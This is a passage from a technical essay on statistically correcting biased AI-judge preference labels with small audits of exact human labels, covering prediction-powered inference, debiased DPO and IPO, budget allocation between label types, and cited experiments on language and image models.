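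It is an open question whether the advantage holds for training language models, which is not a convex problem. The rate $\gamma$ for judges is also unknown. Paing and Jacot cite a value of about 18 for language models, derived from how slowly the models' prediction error falls with added computation. If a judge's bias fell that slowly, halving it would cost about 260,000 times as much, and buying exact labels would be far cheaper.

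All the multilevel methods also assume that the error approaches zero as spending rises. But longer reasoning may only bring a judge closer to the verdict it would reach with unlimited reasoning, which can differ from the exact standard. Comparing two levels of reasoning on thousands of pairs costs little and shows precisely how much the verdicts change. The developer has to run both levels on the audit sample to learn whether the verdicts move towards people's preferences. If $b$ stays the same, the extra reasoning has not removed the bias that matters for training.

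## Correcting the training objective with a small exact sample

A developer can build the correction into the loss before training and minimize that loss with an ordinary optimizer, instead of correcting the judge's gradient during training. Statisticians worked out this kind of correction for averages, where it is easiest to see how much it can help.

### Correcting an average

Take the question of how often people prefer the shorter of two answers. Let $Z$ be the exact label for a comparison, 1 if the shorter answer wins and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde Z$ be the judge's label. The developer has $N$ comparisons with a judge label, and $n$ of them, the audit sample, also have an exact label. The corrected estimate is

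$$\text{avg}_N(\tilde Z) + \text{avg}_n(Z - \tilde Z)$$

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates the bias and removes it. Suppose the judge picks the shorter answer in 54% of 300,000 comparisons. In an audit sample of 400, people pick it 248 times (62%) and the judge 222 times (55.5%). The difference is 6.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 60.5%. The judge's figure is 1.5 points higher on the audit sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many pairs with a good short answer. The correction therefore takes 1.5 points off the 62% measured from people's choices.

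Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Developers now use it widely to evaluate AI systems. Most of that work assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on earlier labels, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

The judge's labels don't have to count in full. With a coefficient $c$, the estimate becomes

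$$\text{avg}_n(Z) + c\,\big[\text{avg}_N(\tilde Z) - \text{avg}_n(\tilde Z)\big]$$

Setting $c=1$ gives the estimate above, and setting $c=0$ leaves out the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $c$ because the two averages in the bracket, which act as a control variate, have the same expected value.

To find the best $c$, let both labels have variance $s^2$, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The quantity $Z - \rho\tilde Z$ is the part of the exact label that the judge's label cannot predict. It is uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$ and has variance $(1-\rho^2)s^2$. Setting $c=\rho$ and regrouping the terms gives

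$$\text{avg}_n(Z - \rho\tilde Z) + \rho\,\text{avg}_N(\tilde Z)$$

These two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var} = s^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right]$$

Any other $c$ raises the variance by $(c-\rho)^2(1/n - 1/N)\,s^2$. If the two labels have different variances, the best $c$ is their covariance divided by the variance of the judge's label.

Counting the judge's labels in full can therefore be worse than ignoring them. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), with $c=1$ the judge's labels add noise when their variance exceeds twice their covariance with the exact labels. If the variances are equal, that means a correlation below 0.5. In the audit that corrected the judge's 54% to 60%, the judge's labels matched the exact ones on 300 of 400 pairs, and the correlation was 0.50. The standard error was 2.4 points with the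 exact labels alone, 2.5 with the correction at $c=1$, and 2.1 with the best $c$.

*PPI++* (2023) extends the tuned correction from averages to any loss and chooses the coefficient from the data. In large samples, the resulting estimate is never worse than one from exact labels alone. Later versions let the coefficient differ between groups of comparisons or use a matrix so that each parameter has its own correction.

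### The most a judge can save

Even with unlimited judge labels, a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variance remains, as with policy gradients, so the $n$ exact labels are worth at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$. If each response wins half the time under both labels, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Agreement | Correlation | Most that 1,000 exact labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1,042 |
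| 75% | 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1,563 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1,961 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2,778 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5,263 |

Disagreement among people also limits how many exact labels a judge can save. If 80% of people prefer the better response in every pair, even a judge that always picks it cannot make 1,000 exact labels more useful than 1,563 exact labels without the judge.

In the example of the shorter answers, the judge makes 400 exact labels as useful as about 530, and the extra 130 or so would cost \$650. Buying 4,000 judge labels for \$200 achieves most of this gain, making the exact labels as useful as about 513. The gain is too small to justify buying 300,000 judge labels.

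Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this ceiling applies to every unbiased method when both labels are yes-or-no and the method treats the labels as random draws, without modelling how they depend on the prompt. This explains why maximum likelihood did no better than the tuned correction in this example, where both gave a standard error of 2.1 points.

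Dorner and colleagues then bounded the correlation when a judge grades a model at least as good as itself. Each answer gets an exact score of 1 (acceptable) or 0. They proved that if the judge agrees with the exact scores at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge's labels can then at most double the effective number of exact labels, however many answers it grades.

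For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 100 of the answers wrongly. The correlation is highest when the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also rejects 100 correct ones, so that half of its rejections are mistakes. In that case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each exact label is worth 1.8 exact labels used without the judge. The correlation is lower if some of the judge's 100 mistakes are wrong answers it accepted. If failures become rarer and the judge still makes as many mistakes as the model, the highest possible $\rho^2$ approaches one half.

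A judge that usually agrees with the exact labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of exact labels needed. If a model passes 95% of safety tests and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts match the exact labels 90.5% of the time. The judge has no bias on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are unsafe. The developer doesn't know in advance that the bias is zero, and checking it takes as many exact labels as measuring the pass rate directly.

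In tests with models from 2023 and 2024, the possible savings were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and treated the judge's own answers as the answer key. The saving exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below two for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above two for the weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

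Without correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and sometimes where the judge is wrong. If we score them against the judge's answers, a classifier is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, so the best classifier gets the lowest score.

A judge can replace more exact labels if judging is easier than answering. When the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, the limit is $2/\varepsilon$, so with a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes, each exact label could do the work of up to ten. A judge with a reference answer may come close to that, but a model that grades its own open-ended writing, as DeepSeek-V4 does, probably won't. The limit also applies to human judges, so crowd workers who are less accurate than the model they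 grade are a weak substitute for expert labels.

### Debiased DPO

Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to the DPO loss and call the result debiased direct preference optimization. Let $Z$ now be 1 if the first response wins, and let $\Delta$ be the policy's margin: the reward it implies for the first response minus the reward it implies for the second. The DPO loss for one comparison is

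$$\ell(\Delta, Z) = \log\big(1+e^{\Delta}\big) - Z\Delta$$

The debiased loss is the average loss on judge labels plus the average difference between the two losses on the audit sample:

$$L = \text{avg}_N\big[\ell(\Delta,\tilde Z)\big] + \text{avg}_n\big[\ell(\Delta,Z) - \ell(\Delta,\tilde Z)\big]$$

The logarithm in the second average does not involve the label, so it cancels:

$$L = \text{avg}_N\big[\ell(\Delta,\tilde Z)\big] - \text{avg}_n\big[(Z-\tilde Z)\,\Delta\big]$$

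An audited pair contributes to the correction only if its judge label and exact label disagree, in which case the correction pushes the margin towards the exact label. If the exact labels come from another source, such as an old dataset, each audited pair also gets a weight, equal to the probability of its two responses under the policy that generated the judge-labelled pairs divided by their probability under the policy that generated the exact-labelled pairs. With a random audit sample, every weight is 1.

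The correction is linear in the margin, which can make training unstable. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence fades once the policy ranks it correctly with a wide margin. The linear term's gradient with respect to the margin stays constant however wide the margin gets. If nothing else in the data counteracts it, the loss has no minimum.

With 1,000 exact labels and 300,000 judge labels, a topic that makes up one comparison in 1,000 has about 300 judge labels and one exact label. Suppose the judge prefers the formal answer on this topic 70% of the time, but in the one audited pair, a person chose the formal answer and the judge chose the informal one. The correction adds this difference of 100 percentage points to the judge's 70%, giving a corrected win rate of 170% for formal answers. If the policy learns one margin for the topic, the loss keeps falling as that margin grows, because no margin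 gives a win probability of 170%. If the person and the judge had disagreed the other way, the corrected rate would be −30%, and training would keep lowering the margin. A hundred audited pairs on the topic would almost certainly keep the corrected rate between 0 and 100%.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, arrived at the same loss for models that generate images, and rewrote it in a way that makes the problem easy to see. It equals ordinary DPO on all $N$ pairs if each audited pair has the target

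$$\tilde Z + \frac{N}{n}\,(Z-\tilde Z)$$

instead of a label of 0 or 1. If a quarter of the pairs have exact labels, a disagreement produces a target of 4 or −3. With 1,000 exact labels among 300,000 pairs, the target is 300 or −299.

A language model has enough parameters to change the margin on one pair while hardly affecting the others, so any audited disagreement could behave like the rare topic. The KL penalty offers little protection. DPO has no separate penalty term and keeps the policy near the reference only because its loss normally has a minimum at a moderate margin. In their theoretical results, Xia and colleagues exclude the problem by assuming that the rewards come from a bounded set, and Pham and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the margins stay within fixed limits.

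A developer can cap the margins, stop training early, or correct only a few features that the audit covers well. A smaller coefficient $c$ weakens the push but does not remove it. In the example with one audited pair, the corrected rate stays above 100% for every positive $c$.

### Whether the saving carries over to training

Xia and colleagues bound how far the reward of the debiased policy can fall below that of the best policy. Up to constants, the bound is

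$$\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat w - w\|\right)$$

Here $v$ is again the complexity of the set of possible policies, $\nu$ is the disagreement rate between the two labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on the reference policy's probabilities and on the weights for audited pairs. The last term comes from errors in estimating those weights and vanishes for a random audit sample.

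With a disagreement rate of 0.2 and 1,000 exact labels, $\nu/n$ is 0.2/1,000, or 1/5,000. The second term of the bound is therefore the same as it would be with 5,000 exact labels and no discount for agreement. Adding the first term, for 300,000 judge labels, makes the bound for the mixed purchase about equal to the bound from spending the whole \$20,000 on 4,000 exact labels.

That comparison overstates the judge's value. When each response wins half the time, an exact label has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between the exact label and the judge's label has a variance of 0.2. When estimating an average, the correction therefore makes each exact label worth 1.25 uncorrected ones, not 5, and tuning $c$ raises this to 1.56. The bound omits the constants that would show this gap. It also has $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, which is tiny for long responses because each one is very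 improbable, so the bound cannot predict the actual loss of reward.

The gain can be smaller still in training, because a policy learns more than an average. Labels vary because pairs differ and because people disagree about the same pair, and both add noise to an estimated average. But a reward model or policy predicts a separate win probability for each pair. If it can represent people's preferences accurately, differences between pairs add no noise to what it learns. The remaining noise comes from disagreement about each pair, which a judge can't remove because it can't predict how the next person will vote.

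Suppose that in every pair, 90% of people prefer the same response. An exact label then has a variance of 0.09 around its pair's win probability, while the correction from a judge that disagrees with people 20% of the time has a variance of about 0.2. With plenty of data and a model that fits, debiased DPO with $c=1$ would therefore be noisier than ordinary DPO on the exact labels in the audit sample.

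In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). VRPO trains a flexible preference model on the human labels, rather than using an AI judge, and uses that model's predictions as the control variate. The correction subtracts the predicted loss on the labelled pairs and adds the predicted loss on new pairs from the reference policy, which need no human labels. It reduces the variance when the main model can't represent people's preferences, and the reduction is larger when the main model's errors differ more from pair to pair. When the main model can represent those preferences, VRPO has no advantage in large samples.

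Real preferences probably fall in the second case, since people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. On Anthropic's dialogue data, VRPO's responses beat those of ordinary DPO in 78% to 81% of comparisons judged by a GPT model. VRPO also beat the strongest alternative, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, but in only 53% to 64% of comparisons. Both methods used the same human labels. VRPO's advantage over DPO was smaller on summaries, where the reference policy differed from the one that generated the labelled responses.

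The factor-of-two limit does not carry over to preference training. It depends on how the judge's agreement rate compares with the evaluated model's success rate. When two responses are shown in random order, the first wins half the time, so the limit would apply only to a judge at chance level. In training, a developer can also exceed the general ceiling by accepting a small bias, as when training on judge labels alone, or by correcting only a few directions known in advance.

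If the developer does neither, the mixed purchase needs an excellent judge. Even if it reached the ceiling for averages, 1,000 exact labels would match 4,000 only if the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.87 with the exact ones, which requires 93% agreement. Few judges of open-ended responses agree with individual people that often, and people often agree with each other less than that.

### Correcting preference probabilities directly

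Xia and colleagues also developed a method that does not need the Bradley–Terry model. Debiased identity preference optimization builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the reference policy, minus a KL penalty. The judge compares new responses from the two policies, and the audit sample corrects its average verdict:

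$$\hat P(\pi) = \text{avg}_N\big[\tilde g(y,y'\mid x)\big] + \text{avg}_n\left[\frac{W_1-W_2}{2}\,(Z-\tilde Z)\right]$$

In the first average, $y$ comes from the policy in training, $y'$ comes from the reference policy, and $\tilde g$ is the judge's probability of preferring $y$. The audited responses came from another policy, and the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ adjust for this. If that other policy was the reference policy, $W_1$ is the first response's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under the reference policy, and $W_2$ is the same ratio for the second response.

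Before training, both ratios are 1 and the correction is zero, which is right for a policy compared with itself. If training makes the first response three times as likely and leaves the second unchanged, a disagreement on that pair has a weight of 1. If it makes the first response 100 times as likely, the weight is 49.5. A few audited pairs can then determine the correction, and this problem grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The algorithm clips extreme weights, which limits the noise but can bring back some bias.

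The method is doubly robust. Errors in the estimated preference probabilities and errors in the weights enter the bound on the policy's loss only as a product, so an accurate estimate of either one protects against errors in the other. Xia and colleagues also prove that the estimate has the lowest possible variance in large samples, but their proof requires the judge's probabilities to approach people's as the sample grows, a condition that a judge with a fixed bias doesn't meet. In the bound for the trained policy, the term for exact labels shrinks as $\sqrt{v/n}$, the same rate as with exact labels alone, and agreement between the judge and people does not reduce it.

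The judge's probability should be either an average over repeated verdicts or a score. The method also has to generate and judge new responses throughout training, while debiased DPO works with a fixed dataset.

### Experiments on language models

Xia and colleagues compared debiased DPO with the two policies mentioned earlier, one trained on a mixture with 80% simulated judge labels and the other on exact labels for every pair. The remaining 20% of pairs in the mixture have both labels and serve as the audit sample. In one further test, Qwen3-30B supplied the exact labels and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B served as the judge. The two models agreed on 62.43% of pairs.

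| Task | Source of judge labels | Mixed labels | Debiased | All exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 40% random flips | 83.92% | 93.30% | 96.14% |
| Summaries | 40% random flips | 65.00% | 78.82% | 80.37% |
| Dialogue | 40% random flips | 55.30% | 67.05% | 68.02% |
| Dialogue | Smaller model | 72.26% | 79.08% | 83.70% |

The figures are win rates, measured against the starting model for reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks. The summary and dialogue results come from the lower of two sampling temperatures.

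Debiasing beats mixing. It closes 77% of the gap between mixed and exact labels on reviews, and about 90% on the other tasks with random flips. It closes 60% with a real model as the judge, which is the most important test because random flips only weaken the signal.

Xia and colleagues did not train a policy on the exact 20% alone, so the results don't show whether the judge labels helped. The formula for averages suggests they may have hurt. When each response wins half the time, the correction with $c=1$ reduces noise only if agreement exceeds 75%, and agreement was about 60% in all these tests. In the review test, 20% of the data would be about 5,000 pairs, which would cost \$25,000 at \$5 per exact label. Ordinary DPO on those pairs might have matched or beaten 93.30%. But judge labels might help by keeping the policy's margins from growing too large, an effect the formula doesn't include.

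The tests of debiased IPO also lack this baseline, but they include a version that gives exact labels more weight. This version adds a second estimate made only from exact labels to the corrected estimate, which amounts to lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.5. The win rate rose in every test, from 87.44% to 89.58% on reviews, and from 71.71% to 77.55% on summaries at the lower temperature. This fits the theory that $c=1$ relies too much on a weak judge. However, adding the second estimate also makes the KL penalty relatively weaker, which may explain part of the improvement.

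Debiased IPO did worse than debiased DPO. On summaries with simulated flips, it scored below the 73.07% reached by an uncorrected version of IPO that trains on a fixed dataset. Training on all exact labels gave 85.28%.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model with Both Human and Artificial Intelligence Feedback Data*, did include an exact-only baseline. They presented their method at a simulation conference, and that field has long used control variates to combine accurate and crude simulators. The method estimates the best $c$ from a first batch of comparisons that have both labels. With several judges, it orders them from most to least accurate and uses each to reduce the noise in the one before.

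They trained TinyLlama, a small language model, on 1,000 human labels and between 1,500 and 2,500 labels from each AI judge, then asked it 80 yes-or-no questions. The score is the percentage of answers that matched the dataset's, averaged over five runs:

| Training labels | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.15 | 1.32 |
| Best AI judge only | 27.91 | 1.98 |
| Human only | 29.36 | 2.57 |
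| Human and one AI judge | 30.72 | 2.39 |
| Human and three AI judges | 31.94 | 2.87 |

The scores fall in the order the theory predicts, but adding one judge to the human labels gained only 1.36 points, or about one question in 80. The standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points. All the scores are far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the test may partly measure whether the model answers yes or no at all. A larger gain was unlikely anyway, because with 1,500 judge labels and 1,000 exact ones, even a perfect judge could only make the exact labels as informative as 1,500 exact labels.

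### Experiments on image models

Pham and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, using two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger SDXL. They trained both on 5,000 image pairs from each of two datasets, FiFA and HPDv2. Humans labelled a quarter of the pairs, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled the rest. They scored the generated images with PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people prefer.

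| Model and dataset | 1,250 exact labels | Mixed labels | Debiased | 5,000 exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

Debiased training beat the exact-only baseline in all four cases and roughly matched training on four times as many exact labels. Across 15 test runs with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the gains on FiFA are not due to random variation in image generation. The HPDv2 results are less informative about the method, because even quadrupling the number of exact labels made almost no difference there.

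It is less certain that the gain comes from information in the judge's labels. Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. Pham and colleagues also tried CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, which agreed with people on only about 50% of pairs, no better than chance. Yet debiased training of SD1.5 on FiFA scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's. With SDXL, CLIP's labels gave 22.57, no better than exact labels alone. The debiased loss sets a target of 4 or −3 for audited pairs where the judge and the human label disagree, so it may have trained SD1.5 harder on the human labels in a fixed number of steps. Ordinary DPO on the 1,250 exact labels with a larger step size would test this explanation.

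In another test, Pham and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with human labels and flipped 20% of them at random. The error rate was about the same as Qwen's, but debiased training scored 21.72, slightly below the 21.76 from training on the exact labels alone. They attribute the difference to patterns in Qwen's errors, which allow corrections to a few pairs to help with similar pairs. Random errors have no pattern to learn. If they are right, simulations with random flips may underestimate how well debiasing corrects a real judge, even though random flips do less harm to rankings before correction.

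Pham and colleagues also kept the human labels at about 1,200 while increasing the judge-labelled pairs from about 3,000 to 98,000. Mixed training peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 judge-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000, as the biased labels outnumbered the exact ones. Debiased training stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. With 98,000 pairs, a pair on which the judge and the human disagree has a target of about 83 or −82, but debiased training remained stable over its 1,000 small steps. The extra 95,000 judge labels, which would cost \$4,750 at \$0.05 each, brought no improvement.

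## Dividing the budget and choosing which comparisons to label

A developer who corrects the judge's bias can still buy too many cheap labels, as the image experiments showed. When to stop buying them depends on how well the judge's labels predict the exact ones and on the price of each kind.

### The best division of the money

With the best coefficient, the corrected estimate of an average has variance

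$$s^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of exact labels, $N$ is the number of judge labels (including one on every audited pair), and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. Let an exact label cost $C_e$ and a judge label $C_j$. One more dollar buys $1/C_e$ exact labels, which lowers the first term by $(1-\rho^2)/(C_e n^2)$. If the dollar goes to judge labels instead, the second term falls by $\rho^2/(C_j N^2)$. At the best division the two reductions are equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one kind of label to the other would help. Setting them equal gives

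$$\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,C_j}{\rho^2\,C_e}}$$

*Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky, 2026) gives the same rule for combining an accurate simulator with any number of cruder ones.

If the judge's labels in the running example have a correlation of 0.6 with the exact labels, the two agree 80% of the time when each response wins half the time. The ratio $n/N$ is then 0.133, and \$20,000 buys about 3,720 exact labels and 27,900 judge labels. The variance is 26% lower than with 4,000 exact labels alone. The table repeats the calculation for other judges.

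| Correlation | Price of a judge label | Exact labels | Judge labels | Variance compared with 4,000 exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | \$0.05 | 3,720 | 27,900 | 26% lower |
| 0.6 | \$0.005 | 3,910 | 92,700 | 33% lower |
| 0.6 | free | 4,000 | unlimited | 36% lower |
| 0.9 | \$0.05 | 3,320 | 68,500 | 72% lower |
| 0.9 | \$0.50 | 2,420 | 15,800 | 48% lower |

A judge's correlation matters much more than its price. Even free labels from the weaker judge reduce the variance by only 36%, and the stronger judge would match that at \$0.82 per label. A developer should therefore usually choose a slow, accurate judge over a fast, less accurate one. However, a correlation of 0.9 requires 95% agreement, which is rarely attainable with labels from individual people.

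A judge can also be too weak or too expensive to be worth using at all. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives a condition that involves both correlation and cost. With two kinds of label, it becomes

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{C_j/C_e} < 1$$

At \$0.05 per label, the correlation has to exceed 0.2, which is equivalent to 60% agreement. At \$0.50, it has to exceed 0.57, or about 79% agreement, which many judges of open-ended answers don't reach.

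The developer doesn't need to know the correlation precisely. If the developer plans for 0.9 and the correlation is really 0.6, the variance falls by 21%, compared with 26% if they had planned for 0.6. But a division far from the best one can increase the variance. At a correlation of 0.6, the mixed purchase of 1,000 exact and 300,000 judge labels has about two and a half times the variance of 4,000 exact labels.

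The formula gives a simple check on how the budget is divided. At the best division, each kind of label contributes the same share of the variance as it takes of the money. Here exact labels take 93% of the budget and contribute 93% of the variance. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a correction for judge scores with exact labels on 5% of the data, at 16 times the price of a judge score. The exact labels contributed about 90% of the variance but took less than half of the money, so by this check a larger exact sample would have been better value. The "exact" labels in that test came from GPT-5 rather than from people.

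### Dividing the budget when a policy learns many things

The same reasoning works for other corrections if we replace $1-\rho^2$ and $\rho^2$ with the variances that apply. Let $A/n$ be the variance from the exact labels and $D/N$ the variance from the judge labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the lowest cost of reaching a standard error of $\tau$ under this assumption:

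$$\text{cost} = \frac{\big(\sqrt{C_e A} + \sqrt{C_j D}\big)^2}{\tau^2}$$

In the earlier example, the reward model has 50 directions, all of the judge's bias lies in five known directions, and the judge agrees with people 75% of the time. Each of the five corrected directions contributes a variance of $0.25/n$ from the exact labels, so $A$ is 1.25. Each of the 50 directions contributes $0.25/N$ from the judge labels, so $D$ is 12.5. The best division is about 3,040 exact and 96,100 judge labels, which gives a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the earlier mixed purchase, 5.0 for judge labels alone and 5.6 for exact labels alone.

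A reward model with many features therefore calls for more judge labels than a single average does, as long as the bias is confined to a few features. If the developer has to correct all 50 directions, $A$ rises to 12.5. The best division of the budget is then about 3,640 exact and 36,400 judge labels, with a typical error of 6.1 points, which is worse than buying either kind alone.

When the developer estimates several quantities together, the judge's errors on one can help predict its errors on another. Dai and colleagues replace the single coefficient in the correction with a matrix, so that, for example, the judge's treatment of length can improve the estimate of how much people value accuracy. A single "effective correlation" then replaces $\rho^2$ in the formula. With 50 features, the matrix has 2,500 entries, far too many to estimate from an audit of 400 pairs. Dai and colleagues cite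 earlier work in which such estimates became unstable with 21 quantities and 100 pilot samples. With a small audit, it is safer to use one coefficient per feature or a single coefficient for all of them.

### Exact labels where the judge errs most

The formula assumes that the developer picks pairs for exact labels at random. But if the judge is nearly always right about arithmetic and often wrong about medical advice, an exact label is more useful on medical advice than on arithmetic.

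In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derived how much more often to label the difficult pairs. They use the plain correction, which counts the judge's labels in full. Let $u(z)$ be the expected squared difference between the exact label and the judge's label on comparison $z$. For yes-or-no labels, this is the probability that the two labels disagree. The best probability of buying an exact label for $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt{u(z)}$, capped at 1. They then divide the difference between the two labels by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased because a pair with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten such pairs.

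Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 4% of easy pairs and 36% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The square roots of these rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so hard pairs should get exact labels three times as often. At the prices in the running example, it is best to get exact labels for about 9% of easy pairs and 27% of hard ones. This reduces the variance by 29% compared with using exact labels alone, while the best uniform rate, 20% of all pairs, reduces it by 12%.

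The developer in that example knows exactly which pairs are hard. In practice, the developer must predict the judge's errors, for instance from how close its probability is to 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often one chatbot beat another on Chatbot Arena prompts, using a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters as the judge. By choosing pairs according to the judge's predicted error, they got the estimate's typical error down to 5 points with about 40% of the budget that exact labels alone required. The exact labels were majority verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are easier for another model to predict than human choices are.

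In a question-answering test with human labels, choosing pairs by predicted error was only slightly better than choosing at random, because the judge's estimated uncertainty varied little between answers and predicted its errors imperfectly. A rule that used the judge's true errors often did much better, so better error prediction could make the approach more useful. Until error prediction improves, choosing pairs at a uniform rate achieves much of the available saving.

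### Routing comparisons to people or models

A more common approach gives each pair one label, from either a person or a model judge, and trains on the combined dataset without a statistical correction. The developer hopes to send people the pairs that the judge would get wrong.

In their main method, Xu and colleagues have people label the pairs that a reward model flags as probably mislabelled, rather than only filtering them out. They train the next reward model on these human labels and the judge labels most likely to be correct, then repeat the cycle. A reward model trained this way can find labels that break the judge's usual pattern, but it is less likely to find a consistent bias. If the judge always rewards bold text, for example, the reward model learns to reward it too and gives those labels high confidence.

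In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the whole mixture of human and language-model labels at once. Their system, HyPER, uses a performance prediction model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a proposed division of the pairs between people and a language model. A routing procedure then searches for the division with the best prediction. To train the prediction model, they built MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with both human and model labels.

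Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures of human and model labels beat those trained on either alone by 7% to 13% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. On other benchmarks, where the reward model picked the best of several responses, the gain was 2% to 3%. The system also worked on preference datasets and base models that were not used in its training. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns, which suggests that sending every difficult or dangerous prompt to people would be a poor rule.

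Building such a router from 10,000 pairs with both labels would cost \$50,500 at the prices used here, two and a half times the whole budget. HyPER saves money only if a developer can reuse a router or spread its cost over many projects. Routing also leaves the judge's bias in every pair sent to the judge. The smaller gains in selecting responses probably predict a trained policy's gains better than the RewardBench results do.

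### Asking people an easier question

People can also provide comparisons, which take less work than exact labels. A moderator may need an hour to establish how harmful a post is, but only a minute to see which of two AI assessments is closer to the truth. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a budget between these two kinds of work. The AI assessments are free, and each post can get a comparison, an exact label or neither.

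Preference-calibrated active learning starts with items that already have exact labels and uses them to estimate how much each kind of human answer would reduce the uncertainty in the final result. It then searches numerically for the probabilities of buying each kind of answer that minimize the variance within the budget. These probabilities can depend on the item. The final estimate weights each exact label by the inverse of its selection probability and uses the comparisons and AI assessments as control variates. In large samples, a further coefficient, estimated from the data, prevents poor predictions from making the result worse than it would be without them.

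Suppose the probabilities are the same for every item, the AI assessments explain 40% of the relevant variance, and adding a quick comparison raises this to 55%. A full label explains all of it, so it adds 60 percentage points while the comparison adds 15. Comparisons are then worth buying if a full label costs more than four times as much as a comparison. Comparisons cannot replace exact labels altogether. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance grows without limit as the share of exact labels approaches zero, unless the comparisons contain all the relevant information.

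They tested the method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe". GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the AI ratings. With exact labels costing 20 to 200 times as much as comparisons, the method gave shorter confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on exact labels, whether or not that alternative used the AI ratings as a control variate. The method's intervals contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended. Letting the probabilities depend on the item shortened the intervals further.

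This test probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers computed each comparison from the human rating instead of asking someone, so the comparisons contained no additional human error. The first stage also used 1,000 exact labels that did not enter the final estimate. At \$5 each, those would cost a quarter of the running budget.

The idea does not transfer directly to pairwise preferences. If two judges pick different winners, asking a person which judge is right is the same as asking for the exact label. If they pick the same winner, the question has no useful answer. Quick comparisons make more sense when the judges give detailed scores, for example on a rubric, and a person needs much longer to produce a full score than to compare two of the judges' scores.

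### Bias that selection exposes

Du and colleagues show that when pairs are chosen for the judge because they are informative, a bias that cancels out over the whole pool can reappear in the chosen pairs. Random selection does not create this risk.

Suppose people have no preference about length, but the judge prefers longer answers when a question is casual and shorter ones when it is technical. A selection rule favours technical questions because their answers differ more.

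| Questions | Share of the pool | Share after selection | People choose the longer answer | Judge chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 50% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Technical | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Over the whole pool, the judge chooses the longer answer half the time, as people do, so a random audit finds no directional bias for length. Among the selected pairs, it chooses the longer answer only 44% of the time. A reward model with a single weight for length learns from these labels that people prefer shorter answers. Adding more judge labels on the selected pairs makes the estimate of that weight more precise but does not correct it.

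In general, if $\omega(z)$ is how many times more common a comparison is after selection than before,

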